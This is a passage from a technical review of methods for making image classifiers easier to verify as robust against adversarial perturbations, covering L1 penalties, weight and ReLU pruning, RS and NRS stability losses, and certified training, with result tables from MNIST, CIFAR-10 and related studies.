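Setting q = 0 forces d = 0, and setting q = 1 forces d = s. If q can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe the triangle relaxation. In the solve step, the commercial program Gurobi branches on the q variables until it finds a misclassified image in the box or proves that none exists. Xiao and colleagues allowed Gurobi 120 seconds per image.

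### Four changes

The first change was an L1 penalty, which suits L-infinity robustness for the reasons given in the previous section. Its coefficient was 2 × 10⁻⁵ on MNIST and 1 × 10⁻⁵ on CIFAR-10, the highest values that did not lower test accuracy. The second change was small-weight pruning, which sets every weight with an absolute value below 0.001 to zero.

The third change, ReLU pruning, removed ReLUs that rarely switch. Xiao and colleagues counted how many training images activated each ReLU. If fewer than 10% did, they replaced the ReLU with the constant zero. If fewer than 10% left it inactive, they replaced it with the identity function, which passes its input on unchanged. The verifier then didn't have to consider active and inactive cases for that ReLU on any image. The last change was RS loss, a term in the training loss that penalises unstable ReLUs.

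Only the L1 penalty and small-weight pruning make weights sparse. ReLU pruning and RS loss act on neurons, so the full sequence does not test weight sparsity alone. The results are also listed in a different order from the one in which the steps are applied. In the published code, *relu stable* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2019), one program trains the network with the L1 and RS terms, another post-processes it, and a third verifies it, so adding RS loss requires training a new network.

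After each change, the certificates apply only to the altered network. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes this as a drawback of training for stability. Its proposed method leaves the network unchanged and looks for neurons that become stable in parts of the verifier's search.

### Results on MNIST at radius 0.1

In the table, the upper limit is the share of images for which the verifier found no misclassified version. The last three columns are averages per image.

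| Network | Certified accuracy | Verifier's upper limit | Undecided share | Unstable ReLUs | Solve time (s) | Build time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 19.00% | 96.00% | 77.00% | 1,517.9 | 2,970.43 | 650.93 |
| + L1 penalty | 82.17% | 95.98% | 13.81% | 505.3 | 21.99 | 79.13 |
| + small-weight pruning | 89.13% | 94.93% | 5.80% | 502.7 | 11.71 | 19.30 |
| + ReLU pruning | 91.58% | 94.45% | 2.87% | 278.2 | 6.43 | 9.61 |
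| + RS loss | 94.33% | 94.38% | 0.05% | 101.0 | 0.49 | 4.98 |

For the first row, Xiao and colleagues tested only 100 images, with a limit of one hour each, because verification was so slow. The other rows cover all 10,000 test images. With 100 images, the 19% figure has a standard error of about 4 points, which is small compared with the jump to 82.17%. The longer limit favoured the original network. After an hour, 77 images were still undecided, and the other 23 had taken about 14 minutes each on average, so a limit of 120 seconds would probably have produced even fewer proofs. The solve times in the first two rows are not comparable, because a time-out counts as 3,600 seconds in the first and 120 in the second.

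From the first row to the last, the undecided share fell by 76.95 points and the upper limit by 1.62 points. The whole gain of 75.33 points in certified accuracy therefore came from images the verifier could now decide. Accuracy under the PGD attack stayed between 95.04% and 95.38%, and test accuracy fell from 99.17% to 98.68%.

These figures do not strictly prove that robustness stayed the same. The true robust accuracy of the network with only the L1 penalty is between 82.17% and 95.25%. The upper bound is its accuracy under PGD attack, which is lower than the verifier's upper bound. The final network's robust accuracy is between 94.33% and 94.38%, so it could be up to 12 points higher than the L1 network's or almost 1 point lower. A large gain is unlikely, though. PGD overestimated the final network's robust accuracy by only about 0.8 points, and if it was about as accurate on the other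 networks, all five have a robust accuracy between 94% and 95%.

Tjeng and colleagues verified a similar network, and their result suggests that most of the undecided images in the second row were robust but slow to verify. The network had the same architecture, adversarial training at the same radius, an L1 penalty and a similar number of unstable ReLUs (546). With a limit of 1,200 seconds per image, its certified accuracy was 92.79%, compared with 82.17% in the table. The two networks had different L1 coefficients, so the time limit may not explain the whole difference.

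### How each change helped

The L1 penalty reduced the share of unstable ReLUs from 32% to 11%, so it worked at least partly by making ReLUs stable. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) separates two causes of slow solving, the number of binary variables and the looseness of the relaxation that the solver uses to discard branches. An L1 penalty can ease both by narrowing the intervals, but Tsay notes that the effect is indirect. The penalty counts every weight equally, although a wide interval in an early layer also widens the intervals in all later layers.

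Small-weight pruning left the number of unstable ReLUs almost unchanged, at 502.7 instead of 505.3, and test accuracy fell by only 0.01 points, yet the undecided share fell by more than half. Pruning must therefore have helped in another way, most likely by giving the solver a smaller problem. Build time fell by three quarters, and Xiao and colleagues found that it depends mainly on the bounding method, which did not change here, and on the number of variables, which depends on how sparse the weights are. The drop in build time also implies that the L1 penalty had left many weights tiny but not exactly zero.

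Tjeng and colleagues had already tested the effect of zero weights on a single trained network, an MNIST classifier with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. They set the smallest weights in each layer to zero and scaled up the others so that the layer's sum of absolute weights stayed the same. This scaling rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that pruning merely lowered the L1 norm and so narrowed the intervals. They used a perturbation radius of 0.1 and a time limit of 1,200 seconds.

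| Weights set to zero (first / second layer) | Test accuracy | Certified accuracy | Upper limit | Undecided share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95.82% | 69.19% | 85.64% | 16.45% |
| 50% / 25% | 95.78% | 74.75% | 85.40% | 10.65% |
| 80% / 25% | 95.78% | 81.74% | 84.97% | 3.23% |
| 90% / 25% | 95.07% | 81.24% | 82.03% | 0.79% |

Pruning to 80% sparsity added more than 12 points of certified accuracy, although the verifier also found slightly more adversarial examples. Going from 80% to 90% again reduced the share of inputs the verifier could not decide, but certified accuracy fell, probably because the network had become less robust. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that zeros speed up the solver by making the problem smaller and by removing very small coefficients, which can cause numerical trouble alongside large ones. They did not report the number of unstable ReLUs after pruning, so greater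 ReLU stability may also have contributed.

ReLU pruning and RS loss both worked mainly by making more ReLUs stable. ReLU pruning reduced the number of unstable ReLUs by 45%, and the network trained with RS loss had 64% fewer than the one before it. They raised certified accuracy by only 2.45 and 2.75 points, partly because they came late in the sequence. When Xiao and colleagues added RS loss, only 2.87% of the images were still undecided, so finishing more proofs could add at most 2.87 points. Solve time, which had no such limit, fell by a factor of 13. The sequence doesn't show how much each change would achieve alone, because it never tests pruning without an L1 penalty or RS loss without sparsity.

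### RS loss and its weaknesses

The product of the signs of l and u would show exactly whether a ReLU is stable, but it is flat almost everywhere and gives training no gradient to follow. Xiao and colleagues therefore used a smooth substitute for each ReLU,

RS loss = −tanh(1 + l·u),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The loss is near −1 for a ReLU that is far from switching, −0.76 when one of the bounds is exactly zero, 0 when l·u = −1, and near 1 when l·u is strongly negative. A coefficient sets its weight relative to the adversarial training loss.

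Training needs new values of l and u at every step, and linear programming would be too slow. Xiao and colleagues used interval arithmetic, usually an improved version that merges consecutive layers wherever the ReLUs between them are always active. In their example, an input z between 0 and 1 feeds two ReLUs, which receive 2 + z and 2 − z. Plain intervals put the sum of the two outputs between 3 and 5. Both ReLUs are always active, so in the improved version z cancels and the sum is exactly 4. This version needs more memory, and they used plain intervals for their larger networks.

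With interval bounds, training penalises every unstable ReLU, but also some stable ones. This did little harm on MNIST at radius 0.1, where training with plain intervals left 158 unstable ReLUs instead of 101 and certified accuracy was 94.32% instead of 94.33%.

To isolate the effect of RS loss, Xiao and colleagues trained MNIST networks that differed only in its coefficient. Raising the coefficient from 0 to 5 × 10⁻⁴ reduced the number of unstable ReLUs by 84% and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered test accuracy by one percentage point. For the network in the table, they used a smaller coefficient of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴.

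The main weakness of the formula is that, like l·u, it depends on the scale of the bounds. If training shrinks the bounds of a ReLU from −2 and 2 to −0.2 and 0.2, the loss drops from almost 1 to −0.74, most of the way to the minimum of −1, yet the ReLU is still unstable. An L1 penalty discourages this shortcut, because the next layer needs larger weights to make up for the shrinkage, and those weights add to the penalty. In the MNIST experiments the number of unstable ReLUs fell, so shrinkage was not the only effect.

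The shortcut is easier in networks with batch normalisation, where a learned weight γ scales the values of each channel just before the ReLU. Li and colleagues found that RS loss had little effect in such networks and that its gradients interfered with training γ. Their NRS loss, −tanh(1 + l·u/γ²), removes this scaling by dividing by γ² and passes no gradient to γ.

Tsay makes a different objection, that RS loss does not reflect how close a ReLU is to being stable. The bounds −0.01 and 100 have the same product as −1 and 1, although raising the lower bound by 0.01 would stabilise the first ReLU. Tsay's alternative penalises the smaller of −l and u, which is 0.01 for the first ReLU and 1 for the second. The objection applies less to the gradient of RS loss than to its value, because the gradient with respect to l is proportional to u. For the first ReLU, RS loss therefore already pushes hard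 on the lower bound, which is the one nearer zero.

The bounds are also specific to one radius. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, argue that networks trained with RS loss become harder to verify when the radius changes, because the bounds shift. They train without bounds, and instead penalize differences between how neurons behave on an image and on a copy altered to bring out such differences. Their results still depended on the radius. For one of their networks, the share of images proved robust fell from 96.6% at radius 0.1 to 46.3% at 0.2 and to zero at 0.3.

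Another replacement for RS loss uses the slope of the triangle's upper edge, u/(u − l), which stays the same when both bounds shrink by the same factor. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) reports higher certified accuracy with it than with RS loss in most comparisons, but usually lower standard accuracy. The two sets of networks also differed in how their ReLUs were replaced with linear functions, so the slope term may not account for all of the gain in certified accuracy.

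### Larger radii and CIFAR-10

Xiao and colleagues repeated the last step in four more settings, comparing a control network with every change except RS loss to one that also had RS loss. Each range for the true robust accuracy runs from the certified accuracy to the lower of two upper limits, one from the PGD attack and one from the verifier.

| Setting | Test accuracy, control / RS | Unstable ReLUs, control / RS | Robust accuracy, control | Robust accuracy, RS |
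|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94% / 98.68% | 278 / 101 | 91.58–94.45% | 94.33–94.38% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40% / 98.10% | 198 / 108 | 86.45–90.71% | 89.79–89.98% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75% / 97.33% | 161 / 102 | 77.99–83.83% | 80.68–81.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64% / 61.12% | 360 / 234 | 45.53–50.23% | 45.93–47.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69% / 40.45% | 666 / 54 | 7.09–31.28% | 20.27–22.74% |

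RS loss raised certified accuracy in all five settings. But in each one, the range for the RS network lies within the range for the control, so none of these comparisons shows whether RS loss made the network more or less robust.

CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is the extreme case. Certified accuracy almost tripled, from 7.09% to 20.27%, which Xiao and colleagues attribute mainly to faster verification. Test accuracy fell by 10 points, and accuracy under the PGD attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%. The RS network's true robust accuracy could be up to 15.7 points higher than the control's or up to 11.0 points lower. The attack results make a lower figure more likely. PGD overestimated the RS network's robust accuracy by between 4.0 and 6.5 points. If the error was similar for the control, which is not guaranteed, the control's true robust accuracy would be about 25% to 27%, higher than the RS network's.

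In one case the results do prove a loss of robustness. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Xiao and colleagues also trained a network with RS loss and plain interval bounds. It was easier to verify, with only 170 unstable ReLUs, and the verifier left just 0.89% of the images undecided. But its robust accuracy was at most 45.33%, slightly below the 45.53% that the verifier had certified for the control. The batch size on CIFAR-10 changed with the bounding method, so RS loss may not be the only cause.

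Larger networks were harder to verify. On MNIST at radius 0.3, a network with four convolutional layers trained with RS loss had slightly higher accuracy under PGD attack than the small network (93.25% versus 92.05%). Its certified accuracy was much lower (59.60% versus 80.68%) because the verifier timed out on 24% of the images.

### Comparison with certified training in 2018

Xiao and colleagues compared their networks with the best published results of certified training. On MNIST at radius 0.1, their certified accuracy was slightly lower than that of Eric Wong and colleagues (94.33% against 96.33%). At radius 0.3, it was much higher than that of Wong and colleagues (80.68% against 56.90%) and about the same as the 82.00% that Matthew Mirman and colleagues reported on 500 images. On CIFAR-10, it was lower than that of both groups.

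These figures reflect differences between verifiers as well as between networks, because the certified-training groups used fast incomplete methods. Tjeng and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running the mixed-integer verifier on networks of the same small architecture, trained with Wong and Kolter's method, which minimises a linear-programming bound on the worst loss.

| Setting | Adversarial training with sparsity and RS loss: test / robust accuracy | Certified training: test / robust accuracy |
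|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.68% / 94.33–94.38% | 98.11% / 95.62% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.10% / 89.79–89.98% | 95.77% / 89.32% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.33% / 80.68–81.70% | 88.60% / 74.21% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 61.12% / 45.93–47.79% | 60.86% / 49.80–50.16% |

The ranges do not overlap in any row, so the differences in robust accuracy are real even though Tjeng and colleagues allowed ten times as long per image. Certified training gave the more robust network at the smallest MNIST radius and on CIFAR-10, while adversarial training with sparsity and RS loss gave the more robust network at the two larger MNIST radii, with much better test accuracy.

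Much of Xiao and colleagues' apparent lead at those larger radii came from the difference in verifiers. At a radius of 0.2, they ran the published code of Wong and colleagues and obtained a certified accuracy of 80.29%, 9.5 points below their own. With the same verifier for both methods, the lead is about half a point.

The CIFAR-10 row also shows that the number of unstable ReLUs is not enough to predict how hard a network is to verify. The certified-trained network had 371 per image, compared with 234 for the RS network, yet the verifier left only 0.36% of its images undecided. The longer time limit helped, and so did the bounds, which ruled out an average of seven of the nine wrong classes before the search began. Xiao and colleagues likewise found that some images with few binary variables took a long time to verify.

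At radius 8/255, Mirman and colleagues had the best result in their comparison, with 35.20% certified accuracy and 54.20% test accuracy, though these were measured on 500 images and at a slightly smaller radius of 7.65/255. The RS network's robust accuracy was at most 22.74%, so even a perfect verifier could not have raised its certified accuracy to 35.20%. Soon after, Zhang and colleagues used CROWN-IBP, an interval-based training method, to reach a certified accuracy of about 93.0% on MNIST at radius 0.3, where the RS network could reach at most 81.70%.

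## Pruning during certified training

Xiao and colleagues made adversarially trained networks sparse so that a verifier could finish more proofs. Certified training already makes proofs easier to find, so pruning might help less there. Li and colleagues (preprint 2022, journal version 2023) pruned networks under both adversarial and certified training and report higher certified accuracy in both cases.

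### Sixteen rounds of pruning and retraining

Their main network has five convolutional layers with batch normalisation and two fully connected layers. They chose it because it was the largest network their verifier could handle on a GPU with 24 GB of memory. The journal version gives its size as 6.7 million weights, but the listed layers add up to about 0.67 million. These layers contain roughly 76,000 ReLUs, twelve times as many as the CIFAR-10 network of Xiao and colleagues.

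In each of 16 rounds, Li and colleagues removed a fifth of the remaining weights, rewound the others to their initial values and trained the network again for as many epochs (passes through the training data) as the dense network. Longer training therefore cannot explain a gain. Unstructured pruning applied only to the convolutional layers, where 16 rounds left 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%, of the weights. The fully connected layers hold 31% of the dense network's weights, so even the sparsest network kept about a third of its weights.

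They tested nine variants:

- magnitude pruning, alone, with RS loss, or with their own NRS loss
- SNIP, which removes the weights to which the training loss is least sensitive
- Taylor pruning, which uses gradients to estimate how much each removal would change the loss
- HYDRA, which learns which weights to keep, alone or with NRS loss
- StructLTH, which applies magnitude pruning, removes the channels with the smallest total of surviving weights, and restores the pruned weights in the other channels
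- network slimming, which puts an L1 penalty on the batch-normalisation weights γ and removes the channels with the smallest γ

The adversarial training used FGSM, a single-step gradient attack, with an added term called GradAlign. The certified training used CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, a technique from *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020). CROWN-IBP normally bounds the margin over each wrong class separately. Loss fusion bounds the training loss directly, as a single output, so the amount of computation no longer grows with the number of classes.

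Li and colleagues used β-CROWN, a complete branch-and-bound verifier for GPUs, with a limit of 300 seconds per image. They ran it on 200 test images from each data set and reported the pruning round with the highest certified accuracy.

### Gains under certified training

The CIFAR-10 results are averages over five random seeds. "Left" is the share of prunable weights that remain, except for StructLTH and slimming, where it is the share of channels that remain.

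| Network | Left, 2/255 | Standard | Certified | Left, 8/255 | Standard | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100% | 54.1% | 43.0% | 100% | 36.1% | 29.3% |
| Magnitude pruning | 13% | 61.0% | 50.1% | 13% | 35.0% | 29.8% |
| SNIP | 4% | 59.8% | 48.4% | 21% | 34.0% | 29.5% |
| Taylor pruning | 5% | 59.9% | 47.6% | 32% | 33.5% | 28.8% |
| HYDRA | 11% | 60.5% | 48.3% | 11% | 34.5% | 29.5% |
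| HYDRA + NRS loss | 5% | 58.0% | 49.0% | 21% | 34.0% | 30.3% |
| Magnitude + RS loss | 13% | 58.6% | 46.3% | 64% | 35.0% | 28.0% |
| Magnitude + NRS loss | 21% | 62.2% | 51.2% | 51% | 39.0% | 31.5% |
| StructLTH | 55% | 57.5% | 44.6% | 63% | 34.6% | 29.4% |
| Network slimming | 79% | 59.2% | 47.5% | 70% | 35.9% | 29.8% |

At 2/255, every variant raised both standard and certified accuracy. At 8/255, the gains in certified accuracy were small, and two variants lowered it. Only magnitude pruning with NRS loss also raised standard accuracy at 8/255.

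Results on the other two data sets resemble those on CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius. On SVHN (photographs of house numbers), certified accuracy at radius 2/255 rose from 62.0% to between 65.3% and 68.3%, and standard accuracy from 76.3% to between 79.5% and 86.0%. On FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), certified accuracy at radius 0.1 rose from 68.8% to between 71.3% and 74.2%, and standard accuracy from 77.2% to between 77.5% and 81.5%.

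The abstract attributes the largest CIFAR-10 gain, 8.2 points, to "standard training", but that gain is the difference between 43.0% and 51.2% in the table, so it comes from certified training. The journal version repeats the error, and neither version reports results for networks with ordinary training.

Easier verification cannot explain most of the gain. Average verification times under certified training were all below 9 seconds, and a time-out takes 300 seconds, so at most 3% of the images can have timed out. Even if the dense CIFAR-10 network was robust on all of those, its robust accuracy at 2/255 was only about 46%, below the 50.1% certified after magnitude pruning. Six of the ten times printed for SVHN match those for CIFAR-10 to the hundredth of a second, which suggests a copying error, but the times for the larger radius and for a second architecture were just as short.

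Much of the gain in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 came with higher standard accuracy. The dense network was certified on 79% of the images it classified correctly, and the magnitude-pruned network on 82%. If that share had stayed at 79%, the higher standard accuracy alone would have raised certified accuracy by about 5.5 of the 7.1 points. On FashionMNIST, the same calculation gives only 0.8 of the 4.7 points, so pruning mainly increased the share of correctly classified images that were certified.

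Li and colleagues suggest that pruning tightens the bounds because it leaves fewer weights. A rough calculation supports this for the start of training. For a neuron with n random incoming weights, the interval width grows in proportion to n, but the typical spread of the neuron's values grows only with √n. Batch normalisation divides by that spread, so the relative width grows with √n. Keeping 13% of the incoming weights would therefore cut the relative width by about 63% in each layer, and narrower intervals add less slack to the certified loss. But random pruning removes just as many weights, and its standard accuracy was so poor that Li and colleagues left it out of their main tables. Which weights are removed must therefore matter as well.

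### Sampling error and the choice of sparsity

With 200 test images, each image counts for half a percentage point, and a certified accuracy near 43% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Averaging over five seeds reduces the variation from training, but not the error from the choice of images, because all five evaluations use the same 200. Li and colleagues say that 200 and 1,000 images gave the same results on average, but give no figures.

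Comparisons between two networks are somewhat more precise because both are tested on the same images, and only the images on which they differ affect the result. If two networks differ on 15% of the images, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points. The 7.1-point gain from magnitude pruning at 2/255 is then unlikely to be due to chance. The further 1.1 points from NRS loss could easily be due to chance, as could the gains of 0.5 and 2.2 points at 8/255.

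Choosing the sparsity by test accuracy adds a bias in favour of pruning. Each pruning method's result is the best of 16 test scores, while the dense network has only one score. If all 16 sparse networks had the same true accuracy as the dense one, and their measured accuracies varied independently with a standard deviation of one point, the best would still score about 1.8 points higher than the dense network on average. A bias of this size would account for most of the largest gain at 8/255, but not for a gain of 7 points. Choosing the sparsity on separate validation images would remove the bias.

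The preprint partly addresses this by comparing two selection rules. For the main results, Li and colleagues averaged results over the five seeds at each pruning round and then picked the best round. Under the alternative rule, they picked the best round for each seed and then averaged. The table shows results under both rules for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, along with certified accuracy from two incomplete verifiers.

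| Pruning method | β-CROWN, one round for all seeds | β-CROWN, best round per seed | CROWN | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 50.1% | 50.3% | 43.6% | 47.2% |
| Magnitude + NRS loss | 51.2% | 51.8% | 43.4% | 47.3% |
| Magnitude + RS loss | 46.3% | 48.6% | 42.1% | 47.5% |
| HYDRA | 48.3% | 49.3% | 43.1% | 46.8% |
| Network slimming | 47.5% | 47.8% | 41.9% | 46.0% |

Choosing a round separately for each seed lets chance affect the results more, yet it raised four of the five results by no more than one point. The gains at 2/255 therefore do not depend on a few training runs in which one round scored well by chance. But both rules use the test images to choose the sparsity, so comparing them does not show how well the chosen networks would do on new images.

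### Adversarial training

Pruning raised certified accuracy far more under adversarial training, but lowered both standard accuracy and attack accuracy. The ranges cover all nine variants.

| Data set and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | dense | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% |
| | pruned | 54.9–62.2% | 48.3–55.4% | 14.0–26.0% |
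| SVHN, 2/255 | dense | 94.8% | 89.2% | 2.0% |
| | pruned | 85.6–92.4% | 75.9–84.4% | 25.2–41.5% |
| FashionMNIST, 0.1 | dense | 85.2% | 81.2% | 1.5% |
| | pruned | 79.3–81.5% | 72.2–78.3% | 22.5–41.5% |

The dense networks were almost impossible to verify. On CIFAR-10, the verifier proved three of 200 images robust and took an average of 279 seconds per image. Pruning with network slimming gave the highest certified accuracy, 26.0%. Attack accuracy fell by 19 points, but the gap between attack accuracy and certified accuracy narrowed from 67.1 to 23.6 points. The gain therefore came from easier verification, and the pruned network was probably less robust than the dense one.

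After magnitude pruning on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained and certified-trained networks had similar standard accuracy (62.2% and 61.0%), but their certified accuracy was 23.5% and 50.1%, respectively. Li and colleagues trained each adversarial network only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. This matters little for gains of 20 points, but it makes the ranking of pruning methods uncertain, because all seven unstructured variants ended with certified accuracy between 22.5% and 25.0% on CIFAR-10.

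Xiao and colleagues did much better with adversarial training at the same radius, reaching 45.93% certified and 61.12% standard accuracy. In their preprint, Li and colleagues attribute this lead to much larger networks, but Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had only 6,244 ReLUs. In the journal version, Li and colleagues make the comparison with a different paper. Xiao and colleagues' smaller network probably helped with verification, and they also used an L1 penalty and ReLU pruning.

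### How NRS loss works

Training can lower RS loss, −tanh(1 + l·u), just by shrinking the bounds, and batch normalisation makes this easy. For a channel with raw value h, batch normalisation computes the ReLU's input as

s = γ · ĥ + β, with ĥ = (h − m)/σ,

where m and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned. If ĥ lies between p and q and γ is positive, the bounds are

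l = γp + β and u = γq + β.

Dividing both bounds by γ gives p + β/γ and q + β/γ, whose product is l·u/γ². Li and colleagues put this product into the RS formula in place of l·u, which gives

NRS loss = −tanh(1 + l·u/γ²).

Since γ² is positive, the new product has the same sign as l·u and is negative for exactly the same ReLUs.

Suppose β = 0 and ĥ ranges from −1.5 to 1.5. If training reduces γ from 1 to 0.2, RS loss falls from 0.85 to −0.72, even though the ReLU is as unstable as before and the next layer can undo the change by multiplying its weights by five. NRS loss stays at 0.85. Rescaling the convolution's weights doesn't lower it either, because σ changes by the same factor when batch normalisation computes it from the current images. NRS loss can therefore fall only if the interval becomes narrower relative to the channel's usual spread or moves away from zero.

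Dividing by γ² doesn't fully remove the incentive to change γ. With β = 0.5 in the same example, the ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 2 at γ = 1, and from 0.2 to 0.8 at γ = 0.2. Shrinking γ therefore makes the ReLU stably active and lowers NRS loss from 0.76 to almost −1. The channel can no longer switch between active and inactive for this input, even if a larger γ would reduce the main training loss. To prevent this, Li and colleagues stop the gradient of NRS loss with respect to γ, so that only the main loss updates γ, while NRS loss still affects the weights of earlier layers. They wanted to leave batch normalisation undisturbed because they found that pruned networks needed it to train properly.

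They also interpret γ as a measure of a channel's importance. With bounds fixed at −1 and 1, NRS loss is −0.64 at γ = 2 and almost 1 at γ = 0.5, so it penalises instability less in channels with a large γ. But γ is an uncertain measure of importance, because the next layer's weights can amplify a channel with a small γ or suppress one with a large γ.

Like RS loss, NRS loss gives almost no gradient to very unstable ReLUs, because the tanh function is nearly flat for strongly negative inputs. At l·u/γ² = −9, the slope is less than a millionth of its maximum. For adversarial training, Li and colleagues computed the bounds with plain interval arithmetic, which is very loose in deep networks without certified training. This may be why the stability terms had so little effect in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adding RS loss to magnitude pruning left certified accuracy at 23.5%, and adding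 NRS loss raised it to 25.0%, a difference of three images.

### Is stability the explanation?

Li and colleagues argue that pruning and NRS loss raise certified accuracy by making neurons more stable. They measure a network's instability by summing −l·u over its ReLUs. Under certified training, instability fell as sparsity rose, and it was highest with magnitude pruning alone, lower with NRS loss and lowest with RS loss. However, RS loss gave lower certified accuracy than magnitude pruning alone in every comparison, so lower instability is not enough to ensure higher certified accuracy.

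| Certified training | Magnitude pruning | With RS loss | With NRS loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 50.1% | 46.3% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.8% | 28.0% | 31.5% |
| SVHN, 2/255 | 67.3% | 65.7% | 68.3% |
| FashionMNIST, 0.1 | 73.5% | 72.5% | 74.0% |

Their explanation is that RS loss lowers instability by changing the batch-normalisation weights, which harms training. The algebra above makes this plausible, since a smaller γ reduces −l·u without stabilising any ReLUs. For the same reason, the drop in instability under NRS loss is not good evidence for their theory. The share of unstable ReLUs would be a better test because it does not depend on scale. They report that share only for adversarial training, where it fell as sparsity rose and followed similar curves for all pruning methods.

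The short verification times also support this. The verifier left few images undecided, so helping it finish by making more ReLUs stable could add little to certified accuracy. More stable ReLUs could still help during training by reducing the slack in the certified loss, which would leave the network freer to fit the data, but the experiments do not isolate this effect.

Two details weaken the comparison between the loss terms. First, the runs with RS or NRS loss used no weight decay, while the other certified-training runs used a small amount. This difference may partly explain the lead of NRS loss over magnitude pruning alone, but not its larger lead over RS loss. Second, the results depend on the choice of pruning round. With the best round for each seed, the deficit of RS loss on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 shrinks from 3.8 to 1.7 points. By interval bounds alone, the network with RS loss has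 the highest certified accuracy, 47.5%, by a tiny margin. This is higher than the 46.3% from β-CROWN in the main results, although Li and colleagues cite the same table as evidence that complete verification always gives the tighter result.

For adversarial training, they also use stability to explain the loss of standard accuracy, arguing that a network whose neurons are all stable is a linear function. That is true only within the box around a single image, because a ReLU can be stably active around one image and stably inactive around another. A network can therefore be linear in every tested box and still be non-linear overall. For example, both ReLUs in the two-neuron network from the first section are stable around (1.5, 1.5) and (−1.5, −1.5) at radius 0.5, but the network's margin, 5 − |x₁ + x₂|, is non-linear. Greater stability may still limit what a network can learn.

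### Certified lottery tickets

At the smaller radii, each of the nine variants produced a certified lottery ticket on all three data sets that matched the dense network in standard and certified accuracy. Some tickets were very sparse. On FashionMNIST, magnitude pruning with NRS loss kept 5% of the prunable weights while raising certified accuracy from 68.8% to 74.0% and standard accuracy from 77.2% to 80.5%.

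At 8/255, Li and colleagues say that most methods again found certified tickets, but their results support this only if "match" is read loosely. Magnitude pruning with NRS loss is the only variant that equals or exceeds the dense network in both accuracies. Six of the others have higher certified accuracy but standard accuracy that is 0.2 to 2.1 points lower, and two are lower in both. With 200 images, both the small deficits and the small gains in certified accuracy may be due to chance.

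The journal abstract refers to the "possible existence" of certified tickets, whereas the preprint stated that the experiments had shown they exist. The more cautious wording fits the results at the larger radius. At the smaller radii, the evidence that sparse networks can match this dense network is fairly strong, because most of the gains are well above zero and a ticket only has to be as good as the dense network. However, finding a ticket saves no training time, because producing a network that keeps 13% of its prunable weights takes nine rounds of pruning, each followed by a full training run.

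### Rewinding and fine-tuning

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues compared rewinding the weights with fine-tuning them under certified training, and concluded that rewinding works better. Fine-tuning always gave lower certified accuracy, and accuracy tended to collapse at the third pruning round.

However, the comparison changed two things at once. The rewinding runs reset the weights and also returned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to its starting value. The fine-tuning runs kept the learning rate the training schedule had reached, a hundredth of the starting value, so the fine-tuned networks may have made too little progress after each round of pruning.

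In *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020) separated these effects for ordinary training. Their method, learning-rate rewinding, keeps the trained weights and restarts only the learning-rate schedule. Both this method and weight rewinding outperformed fine-tuning at a small fixed learning rate, so the improvement did not require returning the weights to earlier values. The same may hold for certified training, but Li and colleagues did not test it.

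### Other networks and an independent rerun

The gains at 2/255 also appeared with a second architecture, a narrow ResNet-18. Pruning raised its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 42.4% to between 43.4% and 49.6%, and magnitude pruning with NRS loss again gave the best result. Li and colleagues also found gains with another certified training method. These repetitions make a chance result less likely. However, the pruned variants within each experiment are not independent confirmations, because they are all compared with the same dense network. If that network trained badly, all of them would look better by comparison.

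The dense network was weak by the standards of the time. At 8/255, *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* reports 46.29% standard and 33.38% certified accuracy for a dense seven-layer network trained with CROWN-IBP and loss fusion. The best pruned network of Li and colleagues had 39.0% and 31.5%. They attribute the gap to the memory limit, which ruled out larger networks. Their results therefore show that pruning improved a small network, but don't show an improvement over the best dense networks.

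They also tested pruning at a larger scale, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at radius 1/255, but the results are unusable. The table gives the dense network a standard accuracy of 83.77% and a certified accuracy of 91.27%, although certified accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy. Both numbers equal the error rates that *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* reports for the same task. Reading the entries as error rates doesn't resolve the problem, because every network would then have a lower error under attack than on unaltered images. Under that reading, pruning would have made standard accuracy worse in every case and never improved certified accuracy.

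Xu and Singh later tried to reproduce pruning with NRS loss, starting from networks trained with SABR. They call it a best-effort reproduction, so its settings may differ from the original. Pruning preserved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 but hardly raised it. At 2/255, certified accuracy was 61.26% without pruning, 61.24% at 50% sparsity and 61.88% at 70%. At 8/255, it was 30.44%, 30.48% and 30.56%. Dense SABR networks without NRS loss did better, with 62.83% at 2/255 and 35.13% at 8/255. On MNIST at radius 0.1, pruning to 70% sparsity lowered certified accuracy from 98.13% to 96.21%.

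## Pruning after certified training

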